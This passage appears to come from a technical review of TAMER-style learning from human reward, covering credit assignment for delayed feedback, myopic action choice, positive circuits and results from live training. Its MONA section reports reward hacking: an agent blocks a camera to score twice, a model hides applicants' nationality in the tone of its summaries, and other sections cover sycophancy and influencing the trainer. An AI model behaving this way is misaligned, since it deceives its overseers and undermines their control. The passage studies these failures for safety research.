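In the VI-TAMER experiments, each key press was worth +1 or −1, and trainers were told that the rate of their feedback determined its strength. Sharing out the signal has this effect because a step's credits from separate presses add up. If a trainer presses the reward key three times in quick succession and a step gets a credit of 0.375 from each press, its label is 3 × 0.375 = 1.125.

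With weighted errors, the three presses create three pairs, each with a target of 1. Together they have a weight of 1.125, but the prediction that minimizes the loss is still 1. In general, if a model could fit each action separately, Deep TAMER's loss would lead it to predict the weighted average of the signals near that action:

Ĥ = sum of (w × h) ÷ sum of w.

With weighted errors, extra presses change the prediction only when a step also receives different signals. Suppose a trainer presses reward three times and punishment once, and a step gets a credit of 0.375 from each of the four signals. Sharing gives the step a label of 0.375 × (3 − 1) = 0.75, while weighting leads to a prediction of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Under the sharing rule, a trainer can mark one action as good and another as excellent by pressing more often for the second, but with weighted errors the trainer would need an interface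 that records stronger approval as a larger h.

An advantage of the average is that, if every press counts as a target of 1, one more press cannot lower a prediction that earlier presses raised to 1. For the robot that had learned to stay still near a ball, one weak reward did lower the prediction.

Sharing also preserves the total reward, because the shares of a signal add up to h. An agent that sums predicted rewards over future steps, such as VI-TAMER, needs this. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) uses the same summed labels in an agent that tries to maximize accumulated human reward. With weighted errors, one signal of +1 becomes a target of +1 for every action in the window, so a planner that summed the predictions would count the signal many times. This does not affect Deep TAMER, which is myopic and never sums its predictions.

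### One signal for 76 actions

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, which ran at about 20 steps per second. They assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, but gave no measurement to support this. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so one signal applies to 3.8/0.05 = 76 actions in the 3.8-second window, each with a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013.

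Since all 76 weights are equal, they only determine which actions to include. In the game, the agent moves up or down to choose a position, releases the ball and can then apply spin once while it rolls. If the trainer approves just after the ball starts to curve towards the pins, the spin gets a target of +1. So does every other step in the window, including those on which the agent did nothing, and perhaps the release and some of the positioning moves.

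The windows of successive signals also overlap. Warnell and colleagues observed about one signal every 25 steps, so a typical action falls within the windows of about three signals. If the trainer approves of one thing and disapproves of another a second later, most of the actions in the first window are also in the second. Those actions get targets of +1 and −1 with equal weight, which average to 0.

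The agent can still learn, because different signals cover different mixtures of actions. A spin that usually comes before approval gets a higher prediction than one that comes before approval and disapproval equally often. Deep TAMER's trainers succeeded in teaching the game. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 signals, which made about 76,000 pairs of an action and a signal, but neighbouring pairs are nearly the same, so they contain much less information than 76,000 separate judgements.

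The wide window may also have suited Bowling. A trainer who waits to see how many pins fall is responding to a release that happened seconds earlier, and the mountain-car window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would miss it every time. The assumed delays vary considerably across experiments:

| Experiment | Assumed delay (seconds) | Length of a step (seconds) | Actions that share a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
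| Mountain car | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.15 | 3 or 4 |
| VI-TAMER in a grid world | 0.15 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 or 2 |
| Nexi robot | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.5 or 2.5 | 1 or 2 |
| Deep TAMER on Bowling | 0.2 to 4 | 0.05 | 76 or 77 |

### Does silence count as zero?

Most actions in a fast task get no signal, so the agent's designer has to decide how to interpret silence. One choice is to treat it as missing data. The 2009 algorithm does this by skipping the update, and Deep TAMER does it by storing only pairs with a weight above zero, so an action that no signal covers never enters its training data.

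The other choice is to treat silence as a reward of zero. With shared labels this happens by default, because every label starts at 0 and stays there if no reward arrives. In the grid-world task, where a simulated robot finds its way through a small maze, VI-TAMER updated its model at every step, whether or not the trainer had responded. For mountain car, Knox and Stone used shared labels but updated the model only when reward came, which the dissertation calls the "reward-only" condition.

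Which choice works better depends on the trainer. Knox and Stone give the example of someone who teaches a robot to come to them by rewarding every move in the right direction and no others. Suppose this trainer once presses the key by mistake when the robot moves away. If silence is treated as missing data, the robot's predicted reward for moving away stays high despite the trainer's later silence. If silence counts as zero, the prediction falls each time the robot repeats the move, and the moves that the trainer keeps rewarding end up with higher predictions.

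If a trainer falls silent because the robot has learned the right moves, counting silence as zero causes the forgetting described earlier, which can happen fast. With VI-TAMER's step size of 0.2 and, in the simplest case, one measurement that always equals 1, each silent repetition multiplies the prediction by 0.8. Ten repetitions reduce a prediction of 1 to about 0.11, barely above the initial 0 for an action the agent has never tried. If silence is treated as missing data, the prediction stays at 1.

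Counting silence as zero also mixes up how good an action is with how often the trainer comments on it. Suppose the trainer sends +1 for one in five repetitions of an excellent move and one in two repetitions of a passable one. If each signal is credited entirely to the move it judged, the average labels are 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent would prefer the passable move. If silence were treated as missing data, both moves would average 1.

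Knox and colleagues solved part of the problem by giving Nexi's trainer a remote control with a button that turned learning on and off. With learning off, the robot could keep acting without learning from the trainer's silence. This protects what the robot has learned once training is over, but leaves unclear what silence means while the trainer is still teaching.

A wider delay window leaves fewer actions unjudged. In mountain car, an action goes unjudged if the trainer sends no signal between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after it. In Deep TAMER, the trainer would have to send no signal for 3.8 seconds, about three times the average gap between signals.

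### When the assumed delay is wrong

In all four experiments in the table above, the designer fixed the delay density in advance, so the agent did not adapt it to the trainer. Suppose a mountain-car trainer always takes 0.7 seconds to respond. The action they are judging is then the fifth most recent, which gets no credit, and the whole signal goes to the three actions that followed it.

The harm this does depends on what those three actions were. To gain speed, the car has to push in one direction for many steps before it reverses, so the actions that get the credit are usually the same as the one that earned it and were taken in nearly the same state. The mistakes occur around the reversals, whose timing is a large part of what the agent has to learn. In a task where each action differs from the last, the same error in the delay would do much more damage.

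This may explain why papers differ on how much a mismatch between the assumed and actual delays matters. *DQN-TAMER* reports that its agent learned successfully even when the actual distribution of delays differed from the assumed one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* warns that a mismatch can greatly affect performance, but also says it is unclear which credit assignment method works best or how crucial it is to solve the problem.

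The switch from separate examples to summed labels does not settle this either. When Knox and Stone used their 2012 program to rebuild two trainers' mountain-car models from the recorded sessions, the models performed "a bit better" than the earlier versions. But other details of the program had also changed, and they attributed the improvement to small implementation differences.

Training Nexi revealed a delay that came from the robot itself. Whenever Nexi switched actions, it took time to change speed, so the trainer briefly saw the old movement after the robot had recorded the new action. A reward for moving forward could therefore be assigned to the turn Nexi had just chosen. Shifting the delay density would not fix this, because the lag occurs only after a change of action. Knox and colleagues instead made the actions longer, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for moving forward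 or staying still, so that the trainer had time to see each one and respond. They also made the robot repeat its previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted reward, which reduced the number of ambiguous changes early in training.

Another approach is to fit the assumed delay to the person or the kind of signal. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* recommends adapting it to the user's level of knowledge. According to the survey of intrinsic feedback, brain signals could be easier to match to behaviour because their timing varies relatively little, but the benefit would probably be smaller where the response builds up gradually, as it may when an error is hard to spot.

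## What can be derived about acting only on predicted immediate reward

A little algebra is enough to work out much of what follows from choosing actions by predicted immediate reward, before anyone trains an agent. The value of an action has two parts, the reward predicted for the action itself and the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

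At γ = 0 the term for future reward disappears, so Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a). Once a TAMER agent has fitted the reward model, it therefore has its action values. Unlike a TAMER agent, an agent that plans ahead must also calculate that term, and recalculate it whenever the model changes. To keep up with its trainer in a maze of only 30 squares, VI-TAMER recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step.

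Knox and Stone conclude that setting γ to 0 reduces reinforcement learning to supervised learning, a much easier problem with better-developed tools for choosing a model. This reduction is exact for calculating values, but the data differ from ordinary supervised learning data because the agent's own choices determine which actions the trainer judges.

### The trainer has to look ahead

Even given the equation, the claim that the action with the highest immediate reward is a good one rests on the premise that trainers look ahead when they judge a move. Suppose a checkers agent can either give up one piece now and capture two on its next turn, or make a quiet move that changes nothing. A trainer who understands the trade sends +1 for the sacrifice, and an agent with γ = 0 learns to make it. Another trainer might only count pieces, sending −1 for the sacrifice and +2 for the capture. The agent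 would then choose the quiet move, because it predicts a reward of 0 for that move and −1 for the sacrifice. With γ = 0.9 it would choose the sacrifice, because −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8.

When the trainer looks ahead, a reinforcement learning algorithm might still be able to use human reward as its reward function, but Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that this would be unnecessary computation because human reward "already defines a policy". Maximizing the sum of the rewards can also make the agent behave worse. If a trainer gives +1 for every move that preserves a winning position, winning in three moves earns 3 and winning in ten earns 10, so an agent that maximizes the total will delay the win.

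In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose the same division of labour for training more capable AI systems. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent maximizes only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They describe Knox and Stone's work as complementary to their own, which addresses *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer would not want.

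### Positive circuits

Suppose an agent is standing next to a goal. Stepping onto it earns a predicted reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also walk in a circle, which earns 0.2 per step for as long as it continues. Circling forever is worth

0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2/(1 − γ).

The return from circling forever exceeds the goal's reward of 1 once γ passes 0.8. It equals 20 at γ = 0.99 and is infinite at γ = 1. An agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.99 never steps onto the goal. It also won't circle for a while and then finish, because one more lap always raises the return when circling forever is worth more than the goal. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the immediate rewards, 0.2 and 1, and steps onto the goal.

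Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A positive circuit is any repeatable loop of behaviour whose total predicted reward is above zero, even if the trainer disapproves of some steps. For example, a four-step loop with rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −0.2 totals 0.8, an average of 0.2 per step. Such loops are likely because trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative.

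Trainers cannot easily fix this by giving a larger reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99 that reward would have to exceed 20, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. Rewarding the approach doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent earns 0.5 for each of ten steps towards the goal and then 1 for reaching it, the whole path is worth about 5.7 at γ = 0.99, far less than the 20 for circling. This is true even though the trainer rewards each step of the path more than twice as much as a step of the circle.

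The same thing happens with coded rewards. When programmers gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for progress towards a goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that lack the safe form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. To achieve this by hand, a trainer would have to punish every retreat exactly as strongly as they had rewarded the approach. Knox and Stone suspect that avoiding all positive circuits may be "severely unnatural" for a trainer.

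Myopia solves the problem only if the trainer also rewards the steps that lead to the goal. Suppose the agent is two steps away, and the trainer gives 0 for approaching, 1 for arriving and 0.2 for each step of circling. An agent with γ = 0 circles, because 0.2 is more than 0. For larger γ, approaching is worth γ and circling forever is worth 0.2/(1 − γ), so the agent goes to the goal when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A moderately far-sighted agent would therefore reach the goal, while a myopic or very far-sighted one would circle. If the trainer gives 0.5 for each step of the approach, the myopic agent reaches the goal from any distance.

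### What happens when every reward goes up by the same amount

Trainers may score the same behavior differently. For a passable step, a lenient trainer might give a small reward and a strict one a small punishment. In the simplest case, the two trainers' rewards differ by a constant. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to every reward in the example where the agent is next to the goal.

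| Constant added | Goal | Circling, γ = 0 | Circling, γ = 0.5 | Circling, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| +0.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 90 |

At γ = 0, the goal is always worth 0.8 more than circling, because each option receives the constant exactly once. At γ = 0.5, adding 0.7 makes the agent circle, and at γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.3 makes it stop circling and take the goal.

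The reason is that this task is *episodic*, meaning that it stops at an end state, after which the agent receives no more reward. A policy that finishes after T steps collects a constant c T times, which adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to its return. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. In a *continuing* task, where the agent keeps receiving reward after it reaches the goal, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same for any γ below 1. The distinction doesn't matter for an agent with γ = 0, because it ignores future reward.

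Knox and Stone reject making all rewards negative so that the agent always tries to finish, because this assumes that every end state is a goal and takes away the trainer's power to decide which ones are. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, the goal is 20 steps away, and falling off a nearby ledge gives −1 and also ends the episode. With γ = 1, walking to the goal gives a total of −2, which is worse than falling, so an agent that maximizes total reward should jump off the ledge.

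Even at γ = 0, a constant added to every reward can affect how the agent learns. In the simplest case, the agent predicts a reward of 0 for actions it has never tried. If a lenient trainer sends +0.2 for a mediocre action, the greedy agent keeps repeating it. If a strict trainer sends −0.1 for the same action, the agent tries something else. Both agents would make the same choices once their models were finished, but the lenient trainer's agent may never receive the signals it needs to finish its model.

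### Generous trainers and later signals

At γ = 0, adding the same amount to the reward for every action in a state doesn't change the agent's choices, even if the amount varies between states. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 more reward for everything a robot does while it is close to them. When the robot is close, all its actions gain 0.5, so their order stays the same. When it is far away, it ignores the extra reward it could earn by coming closer. A robot with γ = 0.99 could gain up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 by staying near the trainer, whatever its task. The same reasoning applies to anything that makes the trainer more generous later, such as putting them in a good mood.

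Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say an agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. When choosing an action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has this incentive over the present and all later states and rewards, while a myopic agent has it only over the present state and reward, including the overseer's present approval.

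A small grid world illustrates the difference. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent that counts later rewards has a reason to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original experiment's neural-network runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this trick 91.5% of the time and the myopic method never did.

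Those runs used exact approval, calculated from a known good policy. Heath then replaced it with a learned model, which is closer to TAMER's situation, and again saw no tricks. But the best agent with learned approval did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to discover a trick that involves two of them, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

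An agent may also do something it has no incentive to do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent's move was the agent's own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its reward in the next round by 1, so a myopic agent should have defected. Agents trained with a simple method that adjusts the policy directly nearly always did. But Q-learning agents with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. These agents could not observe their previous move, although their reward depended on it. Because they tended to repeat their moves, most of their cooperation followed earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher, and they attributed to the current move a reward that came from the previous one. A TAMER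 agent could make the same mistake if its trainer were still pleased about something that the model's inputs don't include.

The incentive also reappeared when an outer procedure repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring agents in a population with copies of the best, even though each agent learned with γ = 0. By the same logic, a designer who trains several TAMER agents and keeps the one that collected the most human reward might be selecting for influence over the trainer.

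The derivation also assumes that the trainer judges an action by whether it seems wise, without waiting to see its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. A language model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When they based approval of the summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Myopic training did not prevent this, because the approval itself now contained the later reward.

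TAMER trainers watch real outcomes, so their signals can also carry some of this information, and how much depends on the delay window. With Deep TAMER's window of 0.2 to 4 seconds, an action that sets up something the trainer approves of three seconds later receives the same +1 target as the approved action. The agent chooses actions with γ = 0, but training still reinforces planning up to about four seconds ahead. The derivation rules out an incentive to influence signals that arrive after the window closes.

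### Failures that myopia does not prevent

An agent that takes the action with the highest prediction will tend to pick actions that its model overestimates. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.3 for standing still in one corner, where the trainer would send 0. At γ = 0, this error affects the agent's choice only when it is already in the corner and 0.3 is the highest prediction there. At γ = 0.99, the predicted return from standing there forever is 30, and still about 27 from ten steps away, so the agent may cross the room to do it. The trainer can correct the error by punishing the action while present, but not after leaving.

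Myopia also doesn't help when the trainer is wrong. If the trainer thinks that burying holes is good Tetris, the agent will learn to bury holes. It will also learn actions that only look good when the trainer judges them. A robot that sweeps toys under a rug may earn the same approval as one that puts them in a box. Myopic agents still have an incentive to control present approval, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that this includes making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. One of their examples is a sycophantic chatbot, which needs only a single response to tell users what they already believe. They recommend that designers keep steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and argue that a trick contained in one step is often easier to detect than one spread over many. In TAMER, the pace of the task usually sets the length of a step, so the designer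 may have little choice.

A myopic agent can also get stuck in a loop if the trainer approves of each step separately. Someone teaching a cleaning robot might reward it for leaving its charger, because it is going to clean, and for returning, because it should not run out of power. If leaving has the highest predicted reward at the charger and returning has the highest just outside it, the robot will go back and forth and clean nothing. At γ = 0, the loop's total reward doesn't matter and can even be negative, as long as each action in the loop has a higher predicted reward than the alternatives in that state.

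### What the trainer and the agent give up

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, compare a TAMER agent's choices to those of pets and young children, and say that its trainer has to micromanage it. If the agent planned ahead, the trainer could in principle give very simple feedback, such as 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step, and the agent would find the shortest route by itself. The same feedback is nearly useless to an agent that considers only immediate reward (γ = 0), because all steps look equally bad until it is next to the goal. The trainer instead has to teach the model to rank the right action first in every square the agent may visit, except where the model generalizes correctly from other squares.

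The agent learns a policy but not the goal it serves. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a door by going down a corridor, and someone leaves a crate in the way. Unless the model's measurements include the crate, the model still predicts the most reward for moving forward, so the robot pushes against the crate until the trainer punishes it. An agent that had learned that the door is valuable could plan another route. Knox and Stone add that such an agent might find better behaviour than its trainer knows.

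The trainer's judgement therefore limits a myopic agent more than it limits one that learns from results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A trainer judging moves one at a time would probably have punished it. A myopic agent can still perform a task better than its trainer could. For example, few people can fly the simulated helicopter, but many can judge how well it is flown.

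### Is human reward a reward, an action value or an advantage?

A trainer's signal could measure three different things. As a reward, it describes only what the action brings at once. As an action value, it also includes everything that follows. An *advantage* is the difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average value of what the policy would do in state s. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour there.

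| If the signal is | Taking the highest at γ = 0 | Adding up signals over time |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Can miss later benefits | Is what the task requires |
| An action value | Works | Counts later benefits repeatedly |
| An advantage | Works | Depends on the policy used for comparison |

For a TAMER agent, action values and advantages are interchangeable. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it cannot change which one comes first. (Taking the highest is certain to give the best policy only if the values assume the best behaviour afterwards. If they assume that the agent carries on as it does now, it gives a policy at least as good as the present one.)

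Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the choice matters much more for an agent that plans ahead. They studied agents that learn from people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but Knox and colleagues assume that people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. If every step gives a reward of −1, any two-step clip totals −2, whether it heads for the goal or away from it, but most people would prefer the one that heads for the goal. From such preferences, an agent learns approximately the *optimal advantage*, which compares each action with the best one available. The best action in each state scores 0 and all others score less.

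With a function of this kind, γ has no effect. If the highest reward in every state is 0, no sequence of actions can earn a total above 0, and always choosing the action with the highest reward earns exactly 0. The value of the next state is therefore always 0 under the best policy, so the equation at the start of this section gives Q = reward for any γ. Planning ahead leads to the same policy as acting greedily but takes more computation.

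A learned function has errors, though, so its highest value in a state may not be exactly 0, and positive circuits can reappear. Knox and colleagues compared greedy choice with planning in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. When they shifted the learned function so that its highest value in each state was 0, the two methods performed identically. Without the shift, the methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the result was as expected from the circuit with the highest total: planning favoured never finishing if that total was positive, and finishing if it was negative. Whether greedy choice or planning did better then depended on whether the task called for finishing.

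Signals from live trainers cannot be exact optimal advantages, because trainers give positive numbers for good actions and an optimal advantage is never above 0. They could be advantages over the agent's current policy, which can be positive. This would also fit the finding that people rate the same step lower when they expect better from the learner. But trainers may not all be measuring the same thing. In the VI-TAMER experiments, they could reward every step they would have taken themselves or save a large reward for reaching the goal. The first strategy labels good actions directly, as TAMER assumes, while the second is much closer to an ordinary reward and would give a myopic agent little guidance until the last step.

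The same question arises with chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow fitted a function to people's preferences between responses, then trained the chatbot to give responses that scored highly, without counting later turns of the conversation. If each response is one action, this amounts to setting γ = 0. The developers called the function a reward model, but if its scores are rewards, ignoring later turns needs a justification that they did not give. If the scores are instead optimal advantages, the highest-scoring response is the best one whatever γ is, and the same training procedure makes sense.

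## Live training on Tetris, mountain car and a physical robot

Experiments with live trainers test whether people send signals good enough for a myopic agent to learn from. Knox and Stone ran the first on Tetris, with five people who had a background in artificial intelligence and four who had none in computer science. Each trainer practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report the third. By the third game of that run, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. The 2008 and 2009 papers describe the same nine trainers, so they count as one result.

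### Tetris: fast learning and a low peak

Knox and Stone compared this with figures that other researchers had published for programs that learn Tetris from the game itself:

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
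| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Within three games of Tetris, TAMER passed a level of performance that the relational learner took 120 games to approach. But the genetic algorithm, which evolves sets of weights, eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

The difference in peaks is too large for details of the comparison to explain, but the difference in speed is less certain. Another version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines on its third game, but it was rejected because it lost what it had learned by the fifth game and later played worse than chance. The most successful methods update only after many games, as many as 500 in one case, which partly explains their zeros at game 3. The table lists policy iteration as taking 1,500 games to reach its peak, but the text of the 2009 paper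 reports several thousand lines after about 50 games, starting from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines. If the text is right, policy iteration may have overtaken TAMER quite early.

Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) on Tetris themselves, and it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. This is closer to a like-for-like comparison because Sarsa(λ), like TAMER, updates its weights a little at a time, but they mention it only in passing.

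The hand-made measurements probably don't account for TAMER's speed. Knox and Stone took them from the work on policy iteration, and the cross-entropy program used a similar set. All of these programs also chose from a list of final placements instead of steering the pieces. But the measurements limit what the result shows, because the agent started with a description of the board that experts already knew to be useful. The three games also don't include the experience of the trainer, who had already practised for two runs and may have played Tetris for years.

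Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The amount of feedback per game rose until the third game, as the games got longer, and then fell sharply although the games stayed about as long. Most agents therefore played with a fixed policy from the sixth game on, and later changes in the average number of lines cleared came mainly from chance in which pieces appeared. In the ninth game, one agent cleared 809 lines, which added about 90 lines to the average across the nine agents, more than the whole average at game 3.

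The trainers stopped so soon that their data provide little evidence about whether a TAMER agent keeps its skill under continued training. Knox and Stone say that theirs was the only Tetris learner of its kind that clearly did not unlearn, but they base this on sessions in which one of them trained the agent.

### Mountain car: a fairer comparison

For mountain car, Knox and Stone ran the competing agents themselves and gave them the same kind of model as TAMER. Nineteen people each trained agents for three runs of twenty episodes. Each episode was one attempt to get the car up the hill from a random point near the bottom. The car lost one point per time step, so a higher score meant a faster climb. The first run was practice, and the results combine the other two.

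Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to maximize reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. They tuned each version by varying one setting at a time, keeping the best value and repeating this at least fifty times.

On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then performed about as well. TAMER's total reward stayed ahead of both versions' throughout. With the five best trainers, TAMER consistently beat both versions, and with the five worst it did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version.

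This gap between trainers is probably somewhat exaggerated. Knox and Stone picked the best and worst five by their scores over all three runs, then compared them on some of those same runs, so some of the "best" trainers were just lucky. Picking them by the practice run and comparing them on the other two would have avoided this. Still, the gap suggests that whether TAMER beats a well-tuned learner can depend on who does the training. Technical background did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, but four people are too few to establish this.

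The learning curves also exclude preparation on both sides. The Sarsa agents needed many tuning runs before their first recorded episode, and the trainers had a practice run. On a physical machine, where every attempt uses time or other resources, the tuning would be the greater burden.

Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy sooner than autonomous learners, but that well-tuned autonomous learners eventually perform better. Mountain car is the stronger evidence that TAMER learns faster. The evidence that autonomous learners end up better comes from Tetris, because the two approaches were roughly tied after twenty episodes of mountain car.

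### How often does training fail?

Averages over nine or nineteen prepared trainers can hide complete failures. In *How humans teach agents*, undergraduates trained Tetris agents after only a short practice period. When Knox and colleagues tested 79 of these agents after 720 placements, 47 cleared more than 100 lines per game, 23 cleared one or none, and only nine fell in between.

Most of the failures probably came from the 60 trainers whose agents sometimes chose a worse move by design. Of the 19 trainers with ordinary greedy agents, 16 trained them to clear more than 10 lines consistently. This suggests that ordinary TAMER fails for about one in six inexperienced trainers, although with only 19 people the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

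The bad moves were meant to draw more feedback from trainers who had gone quiet. As a control, the agents for half of the 60 trainers timed their bad moves by the feedback record of a trainer from the other half, so the moves did not depend on the feedback of the person watching. Across all 79 trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. Only after Knox and colleagues removed the unsuccessful trainers was it higher with the agents that responded to their own trainer, and the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The greedy agents learned to play significantly better than either of the other groups, so bad moves look like a poor way to train an agent even if they do attract more feedback.

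An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people judge differently when they know they are teaching. Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the agent was learning from them and 30 others that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by more than four to one on both measures. This fits TAMER's assumption that a signal is a judgement of the behaviour, but the groups may have judged differently and the algorithm may have learned about equally well from both.

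### What trainers see changes what they send

Showing trainers more about the agent might keep them from stopping early. Li, Hung and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). They recruited 70 people to train Tetris agents online as often as they liked for a week, and analysed the 51 who did so properly. Sixteen used the ordinary display. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, measured by how much the board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. The learning algorithm used neither chart, so the charts could affect the agents only through the trainers.

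| Display | Trainers | Feedback compared with the ordinary display | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in play were not (p = 0.27 for past performance and p = 0.24 for uncertainty), so the data don't fully support the paper's statement that the performance chart improved the agents. In this experiment, nearly five times as much feedback did not produce a clearly better agent.

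Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the maxim "you get what you measure". Any signal, right or wrong, lowered the uncertainty bar on similar boards, so a trainer could improve the chart without teaching the agent anything. Li, Whiteson and colleagues simulated this in a longer analysis of the same 51 people, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They took the recordings from the ordinary display and, wherever the trainer had stayed silent, added a random reward or punishment with a fixed probability. When that probability was 25%, the retrained agents had about the same performance and average uncertainty as those of the real uncertainty group.

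The match makes distraction a plausible cause, but it doesn't directly show that trainers sent random signals. The same simulation needed a probability of 50% to reproduce the uncertainty seen after the first 400 placements, but at 50% the agents played too badly. Li and colleagues interpret this as trainers becoming more careless once the agent stopped improving. They also found that trainers in this group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall middle and low sides, which they thought would not help the agent learn.

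The table also shows that the low peak in the first Tetris experiment was not the limit of what people can teach by approval and disapproval. The agents with the ordinary display cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game, about fourteen times the average from that experiment. They used the 46 measurements from Knox and Stone's public demonstration, which may explain much of the gain. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues gave trainers a week and tested each finished policy over 20 games, whereas Knox and Stone counted lines during training.

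Competition is another way to hold a trainer's attention. In *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues studied agents that gave their trainers competitive feedback. According to the group's later summary, these trainers gave more feedback and their agents ended up performing better.

That summary comes from *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), which reports a much larger experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. There, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Groups of up to four relatives or friends trained their own agents in the same room for 15 minutes, and in two of the four conditions they could see one another's scores on a leaderboard. Only key presses trained the agents, because software could not read faces accurately enough in real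 time, but in two conditions the experimenters told trainers that their facial expressions would also count as feedback. Li and colleagues later predicted the key presses from recordings of the faces and found that a simulated agent could learn from the predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for trainers who had been asked to use their faces, and competition improved them further.

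Li and colleagues analyzed data from 498 of the 561 visitors. The 63 they left out included some who had not understood the instructions or had rapidly alternated reward and punishment at random. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of facial expressions, but the remaining data can't show how well TAMER works for anyone who walks up to it.

Before the museum study, Li trained the Mario agent on the easiest level, and it reached 120 points within 12 episodes. In published results, a Sarsa agent took about 500 episodes to reach a similar score. A version of Sarsa with a more structured description of the game took about 50, and after 300 it reached 149.48 points, nearly the best possible. The Tetris results show the same pattern and have the same weakness, since both comparisons set an expert trainer's agent against figures from other papers.

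### Five behaviours on one robot

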